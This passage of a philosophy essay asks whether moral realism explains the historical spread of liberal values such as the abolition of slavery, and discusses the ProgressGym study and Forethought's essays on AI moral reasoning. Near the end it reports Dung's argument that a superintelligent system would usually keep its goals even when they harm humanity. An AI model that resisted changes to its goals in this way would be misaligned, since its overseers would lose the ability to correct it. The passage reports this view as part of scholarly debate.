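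Some realists would welcome the appeal to empathy. Colin Marshall argues that empathy is one way of detecting moral truth, so that someone who feels for a slave is perceiving that slavery is wrong. Cofnas answers that evolutionary biologists explain empathy by the benefits of helping relatives and exchanging favors, and that the realist has to show why it would also track moral truth. The strength of this answer depends on that of evolutionary debunking in general, which Huemer disputes. Those benefits also don't directly explain why a reader in Boston wept over *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, since the reader was not helping a relative or expecting a favor. The debunker has to say that novels and drawings set off a response that evolved for other purposes, which seems quite likely. Huemer cannot easily adopt Marshall's reply, because he credits moral knowledge to reason and lists emotions among the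 influences that can distort it.

### Hanson's test

The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress*, compares moral learning with a single common cause, wealth. He derives three predictions from the theory that humanity is rationally learning moral truths:

- Moral beliefs should change fastest when people are gaining relevant experience or thinking hardest.
- People should learn mostly from one another, so moral learning might explain the world's average views but not much of the difference between countries.
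- Beliefs should follow a random walk, because a rational person who can foresee that she will become more opposed to slavery should already be more opposed to it.

Hanson thinks rising wealth explains the spread of liberal values better than moral truth does. He reports that studies of how values differ between nations find two main dimensions, and that a country's position on one of them is closely tied to its wealth. Countries move along this dimension as they get richer, and move unusually far when their wealth suddenly jumps.

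The prediction of a random walk is only a weak objection to Huemer's argument. It holds for ideally rational learners, but he describes societies that are held back by culture and correct their errors slowly. Such slow correction would produce a steady trend. A realist can also answer the first prediction by pointing to the recent spread of schooling and printing. The differences between countries are harder for Huemer to explain, because news of a moral discovery should reach poor countries as well as rich ones.

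Hanson also answers Huemer's point about aristocrats. He reports that richer people within a country do not hold these values more strongly, but says that patterns between societies can differ from patterns within them. Rich people save more than their poorer neighbors, for example, yet rich societies do not save more than poor ones. His argument that wealth usually causes the things that correlate with it, such as roads and televisions, is less convincing, because roads also make a country richer and liberal institutions might too.

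### Why slavery ended

Huemer explains the abolition of slavery by its injustice, in five steps:

1. Human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they generally regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably abolish slavery in time.

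An antirealist will reject the first step. Even if it is true, it doesn't explain when abolition succeeded. Hopster asks why this happened in the nineteenth century, when arguments against slavery were much older. If the people who made those arguments were recognizing a moral truth, it is puzzling that they persuaded so few others for so long.

Hopster prefers the explanation of the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that people went along with slavery because they could not imagine doing without it, not because they failed to notice that it might be wrong. The market economy and wage labor gave them a practical alternative. Abolitionists could then win with moral arguments that would have failed before.

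Pleasants does not need to claim that slavery had become unprofitable, which would be hard to defend. An essay in The New York Review of Books says that slavery in the New World was very productive and profitable, and that abolition generally went against economic self-interest. The historian Seymour Drescher called Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 an act of "econocide". Alexander's character notes that in the United States the line between free and slave states roughly followed the climate for growing cotton, so Northerners rejected slavery without ever having been tempted by it. This explanation fits America better than Britain, which gave up a lucrative trade.

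The British case suggests that moral conviction had influence, which counts against explanations based on profit alone. But antirealists accept that people sometimes make sacrifices for their convictions. They deny that the truth of a conviction helps explain why people came to hold it.

### Is moral truth redundant?

Hopster argues that the trend can be explained more simply without moral truth. A realist can accept everything he says about industry, social pressure and consistency, but must add that people also recognized truths independent of their attitudes. If the rest of the explanation is enough, historians should drop the addition. Hopster admits that this appeal to simplicity works only if the two explanations are otherwise nearly the same. Arvan considers the possibility that moral truth and self-interest both pushed societies toward liberalism. He thinks this could be so, but that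 the trend would then be no evidence that independent moral truths played a part, because self-interest would have produced it anyway.

A realist can reply that economic change removed a bias. A slaveholder has a strong motive to believe that slavery is permissible, and a society that cannot imagine another way to produce its food has a similar motive. Wage labor weakens this motive, and people can then see that slavery was always wrong. Greater wealth and less disease might also help by reducing fear. The reply is not ad hoc, because people ordinarily distrust the judgment of anyone who profits from it, and Huemer's account already includes distorting influences. The reply would also explain the timing of abolition.

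However, the new conditions also gave people motives to adopt liberal values. A merchant who deals with strangers benefits from norms of fair treatment. Alexander's character argues that guns gave ordinary people military importance, which probably led to democracy and the values that go with it. On this view, people exchanged one set of pressures for another. A realist who calls only the older set a bias needs a way to identify biases without assuming that liberal values are correct.

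The most useful cases are those in which people became more liberal with little to gain, such as concern for animals. Animals cannot protest or bargain, yet Cofnas reports that people throughout the world increasingly care about their welfare. The self-interest of the oppressed does not explain this, though empathy might. Alexander's character predicts that people will discover a respect for animal rights as soon as someone invents a good substitute for meat. Realists and antirealists would both expect that change in opinion, realists because the substitute would remove a bias and antirealists because it would make compassion easier.

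Economic history is therefore compatible with realism, but Huemer needs it to support realism. For that, he has to show that people without a stake in the outcome were using reason to discover moral truths rather than just working out what their existing sympathies implied.

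## How moral truth could be known and what better reasoners would conclude

Huemer's third premise is that liberal realism can explain the liberal trend. On his account, some people in each generation see slightly more of the moral truth than their contemporaries, and they persuade the rest. But he allows that moral facts may not cause anything, which makes it hard to explain how anyone's beliefs could come to match them.

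### Knowing facts that cause nothing

People usually learn about something because it affects them in some way. A doctor knows a patient has a fever because the fever raises the reading on a thermometer. If the injustice of slavery has no effects, it seems abolitionists could have recognized it only by luck.

Huemer replies that mathematics raises the same problem. The fact that 17 is a prime number doesn't seem to cause anything, yet people know it. So either abstract facts can have effects, in which case moral facts might too, or people can know about things that have no effects. Huemer aims this reply at philosophers who accept such knowledge in mathematics but find it suspicious in ethics.

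The comparison also shows how a fact without effects could help to explain history. If the pupils at a school get steadily better at arithmetic, the fact that 17 is prime helps to explain why more of them say so each year, even though the fact has no effect on them. Their growing skill causes the change, and we can predict from the fact what skilled pupils will say. Huemer's explanation of abolition has the same structure, so it works only if people have some skill at finding moral truths.

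Hopster argues that Huemer's explanation is incomplete because he never says how reformers intuit these truths, or how other people can tell that the reformers' intuitions are reliable. Philosophers of mathematics have a similar unsolved problem, named after Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field, but people could trust arithmetic long before anyone raised it. The question of whose intuitions to trust is more pressing in ethics. Huemer defines an intuition as how something seems to a person when she thinks about it, before she starts to reason, and slaveholders also had intuitions in this sense. In earlier work he suggested that intuitions about concrete cases are more prone to bias than formal ones, but a slaveholder can accept every formal principle of the kind he meant, such as the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

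Errors in mathematics are also easier to discover than moral errors. Two people who disagree about a proof can go through it line by line, and an engineer who miscalculates a load may see the bridge collapse, but someone who is wrong about slavery may never face a consequence that reveals the mistake. The comparison with mathematics therefore removes one reason to think that moral knowledge is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone has such knowledge. Huemer still relies on the liberal trend to show that.

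### A dilemma for non-naturalists

Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, turns the trend against Huemer. He accepts that societies have made moral progress and that they did so too quickly for evolution to explain it. His target is non-naturalism, the view that moral facts are independent of our attitudes and cause nothing, and that we know some of them through rational intuition. He models his argument on Street's dilemma:

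1. Contingent influences shape our moral attitudes to a significant extent.
2. Either these influences have some relation to the non-natural moral facts, or they do not.
3. If they do not, they have almost certainly led us away from those facts.
4. If they do, they tend to give us knowledge of those facts, but no good explanation of moral progress is likely to include this.
5. So we do not know the non-natural moral facts.

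An influence is contingent in this sense if it can change people's attitudes without reliably connecting those attitudes to moral truth. Evolution is one such influence, but Leffler emphasizes culture and psychology more. People adopt the beliefs of their own group, avoid those of rival groups and reason from the values they already have.

Leffler avoids a well-known reply to Street by emphasizing culture rather than evolution. The philosopher David Enoch suggests that survival really is good, so evolution led people toward a moral truth when it led them to value survival. Leffler answers that this explanation could work for a single species with a single evolutionary history, but almost any moral opinion can become fashionable, and no single factor is likely to make all these fashions match the truth. He gives the same answer to the idea that moral insight is a byproduct of a general ability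 to form true beliefs, although he thinks this idea is a very strong reply to Street.

But Huemer does not claim that culture in general is reliable. If reformers keep pushing culture in the right direction, as he thinks they do, its influence is not contingent in Leffler's sense. The dilemma therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

Leffler defends that premise by judging Huemer's theory by the standards of social science. He compares it with the hypothesis that trade makes countries more peaceful by improving people's opinions of foreigners. Researchers can check whether peace follows trade, but Huemer's theory does not predict when or where anyone will grasp a moral truth. Grasping a truth may also look exactly like grasping a falsehood, both to the person doing it and to everyone else. The theory also requires a kind of fact and a kind of intuition that social scientists do not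 otherwise assume.

The complaint about predictions is the stronger of the two. A historian can explain why mathematicians accept a theorem by saying that they found a proof, and nobody objects that numbers have no place in social science. But she can also say when they found it and what the steps were. Huemer could make his theory easier to test by saying more about the reformers. For example, if they were less biased than their contemporaries, they should also have made fewer mistakes about matters unrelated to morality.

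Leffler then concludes that non-naturalism is false, assuming that if nobody knows any non-natural moral facts, there aren't any. He admits that one could reject this assumption. Huemer would gain little by doing so, since the realism he defends includes the claim that people have some moral knowledge.

### Moral facts that have effects

The dilemma does not threaten realists who think moral facts have effects. Philosophers called Cornell realists hold that the badness of slavery may have helped cause its abolition. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that repressive moral systems tend to provoke unrest and so undermine themselves. If injustice consists partly in harm to people's interests, it can cause a revolt in the same way hunger can.

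Andrés Luco develops a theory of this kind in *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress* (2019). As Arvan describes it, moral thinking evolved because it helped people cooperate. To think morally is to judge what impartially promotes well-being in a group of interacting people, of any size. Luco holds that moral facts are natural facts about what does so, and that moral thinking tends to favor emancipation.

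Luco's realism fits the history better than Huemer's. It doesn't require people to know about facts that have no effects, and Luco can treat protest, trade and empathy as ways people learned about one another's well-being. But Arvan objects that natural facts are only facts about how things are, and Luco has to explain why anyone ought to promote well-being. If he says that this is a further, non-natural fact, he faces the same redundancy objection as Huemer. If he says that promoting well-being serves people's own ends, he has adopted Arvan's theory.

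A naturalist could reject both options and say that being right is the same thing as promoting well-being, as water is the same thing as H2O. Chemists could support their claim by showing that H2O explains how water behaves. But the trend toward liberal values cannot settle the naturalist's disagreement with an antirealist, who can accept everything Luco says about well-being and history and deny only that these facts determine what everyone ought to do.

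Arvan himself holds that moral truths are requirements of enlightened self-interest. They are truths about how people can best achieve their own ends, including any ends that come from sympathy. Philosophers have given several accounts of why self-interest should lead to liberal values:

- **Gauthier** argues that markets produce harms as well as goods, such as pollution and concentrated power. People can protect themselves by agreeing on common rules, but they can expect others to accept only rules that are fair.
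- **Arvan** argues that nobody knows what her future will be like, and that people who break norms against theft or violence often ruin their own lives. It is therefore prudent to avoid breaking such norms, and to act on principles that one could justify to others.
- **Vanderschraaf** uses models in which people learn from experience how to bargain, and finds that the resulting conventions cluster around an egalitarian solution.

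Each theory describes a process by which societies would become more liberal, so historians can look for evidence of it. Arvan thinks Cofnas's history is good evidence for theories of this kind. When oppressed people revolt, they make oppression harmful to their oppressors, so the oppressors eventually gain from reform too.

This may be true over several generations, but individuals don't live that long. Arvan concedes that kings, tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from illiberal systems all their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral norms apply to them. A Virginia planter who died rich in 1780 had probably benefited from slavery, and later generations suffered the Civil War. Few people who condemn slavery would say that he did nothing wrong.

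Arvan's theory is also not moral realism in Huemer's sense, because it makes moral truths depend on what people want. Arvan defines realism more broadly, as the view that moral claims are meant to report facts and are true if they get the facts right. Even Street might count as a realist by that definition. So even if the trend supports Arvan's theory, it does not support the kind of moral truth Huemer set out to defend.

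### Extending the trend

Huemer writes that future generations will undoubtedly make further moral progress. We can guess where it will lead by extending the trend, or by asking what caused the trend and whether that cause will continue. The two methods can give different answers. For example, someone extending the trend in 1750 would have predicted ever more colonies.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ways of extending the trend with language models. They worry that AI systems will learn the moral errors of the present and reinforce them in their users, and they want systems that can anticipate moral progress instead. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained copies of two sizes of the language model Llama 3 on texts from that century. The resulting 18 models stood in for the people of each period. They measured the models' values with 5,104 questions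 grouped into 19 dimensions.

They then trained an AI on the preferences of one simulated century after another and scored how closely it matched the values of later centuries. The table gives each approach's best score under two common methods of training a model on preferences, RLHF and DPO.

| Approach | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the latest century's values | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Simple extrapolation | 27.2 | 31.3 |
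| More complex extrapolation | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Extrapolation helped under one training method and did slightly worse than no extrapolation under the other. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and there are good reasons for caution. Llama 3 was trained on modern texts before the historical ones, which were almost all in English. They also found that their models had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. An AI scores higher the closer it comes to later values, whatever those are, so a high score would show that it was good at forecasting moral opinion, not that it knew what is right.

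### Continuing the process

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will agree about what is good, argues that past moral progress is only weak evidence of more to come. Liberal values may have spread for reasons that would not necessarily lead to further progress. Their spread may have been a historical accident that would have gone differently if China had industrialized first. Industrial economies may favor liberal societies, but that could stop once machines leave human labor with no economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely.

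Many past reforms also came about because the victims could protest. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot protest. Forethought adds that engineers might someday design digital minds that never complain about their servitude.

The explanations of the trend differ most clearly in what they predict for a reasoner with more knowledge and less bias than any human, but no empathy and no need for anyone's cooperation.

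| Explanation | What made people more liberal | Prediction for this reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational intuition | Reason overcame bias | It accepts liberal values, or more accurate ones that humans have not yet reached |
| Self-interest and empathy | Oppressed people demanded respect, and others sympathized | It has no tendency to become liberal |
| Consistency reasoning | People tried to treat like cases alike | It makes its values more consistent, but they need not become liberal |
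| Enlightened self-interest | People gained from fair cooperation | It has no reason to be fair, unless it might need others later |

Only Huemer's theory predicts that such a reasoner would move toward liberal values whatever it valued at first. A lack of empathy might even help the reasoner, because Huemer lists emotions among the influences that distort moral beliefs. He also thinks people know moral and mathematical truths through the same capacity, so a reasoner who is much better at mathematics should, other things being equal, also be better at ethics.

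That inference may fail even if there are moral truths. An essay in Forethought's newsletter discusses the hope that AI systems that reason very well about other subjects would also reason well about philosophy, but notes that the right way to reason may depend on whether answers can be verified.

It is also hard to predict from Huemer's theory what the reasoner would conclude. He thinks culture limits how far reformers can see beyond their own society. A reasoner without that limit might reach conclusions that seem as outrageous to liberals today as tolerating atheists seemed to Locke. If people trusted it only when it agreed with them, they would reject its discoveries along with its mistakes. They would need some way to tell the two apart, and Huemer does not provide one.

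Consistency alone would not make a reasoner without empathy liberal. Someone who defends factory farming but condemns dog fights could become consistent by accepting both. Most meat-eaters would find that repugnant, but a reasoner without empathy might not.

### Would independent reasoners agree?

Reasoners of very different kinds could, in principle, provide a better test of realism than human history, because all human societies share an evolutionary past and most have traded with and copied one another. Forethought suggests thinking about realism by asking whether humans, aliens and AIs would converge on the same ethical views under the right conditions. If they did, and the aliens and AIs had neither human emotions nor any need to cooperate, the antirealist explanations of the liberal trend would not explain the convergence. Today's language models cannot provide this test because they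 learn from human writing.

Forethought expects little convergence if there are no objective moral truths. People may agree about morality today partly because they have done so little moral reflection, just as two people who set out from the same place will still be close together after walking ten meters in any direction but may be far apart after 100 miles. Everyone wants health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose, but people may disagree more once they have plenty of both and must decide what to use them for. Even two people who think only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best.

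If there are objective moral truths, reasoners might learn them without acting on them. But some realists think a sufficiently rational being would care about what is truly good. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will come on a Tuesday. His indifference to Tuesday pains seems irrational, not just unusual, and a superintelligent being would presumably notice if its own goals were equally arbitrary.

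In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung argues that a superintelligent system would usually keep its goals, even if it were very good at moral judgment and the goals were bad for humanity. It would have the same kind of reason as a player who wants his team to win and avoids changing that goal because he might then join the other side.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. If they don't, a reasoner could know that slavery is wrong and not care. If moral beliefs do motivate people, Forethought points out that people may prefer not to learn moral truths that would make them act against their own interests. This may be why people dislike lectures about giving to charity.

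Huemer's explanation of abolition does not settle this question. It relies on the premise that humans tend to abolish practices they regard as seriously unjust. Most humans have some empathy and depend on one another, so the premise gives no reason to expect the same of a reasoner who has no empathy and depends on nobody.
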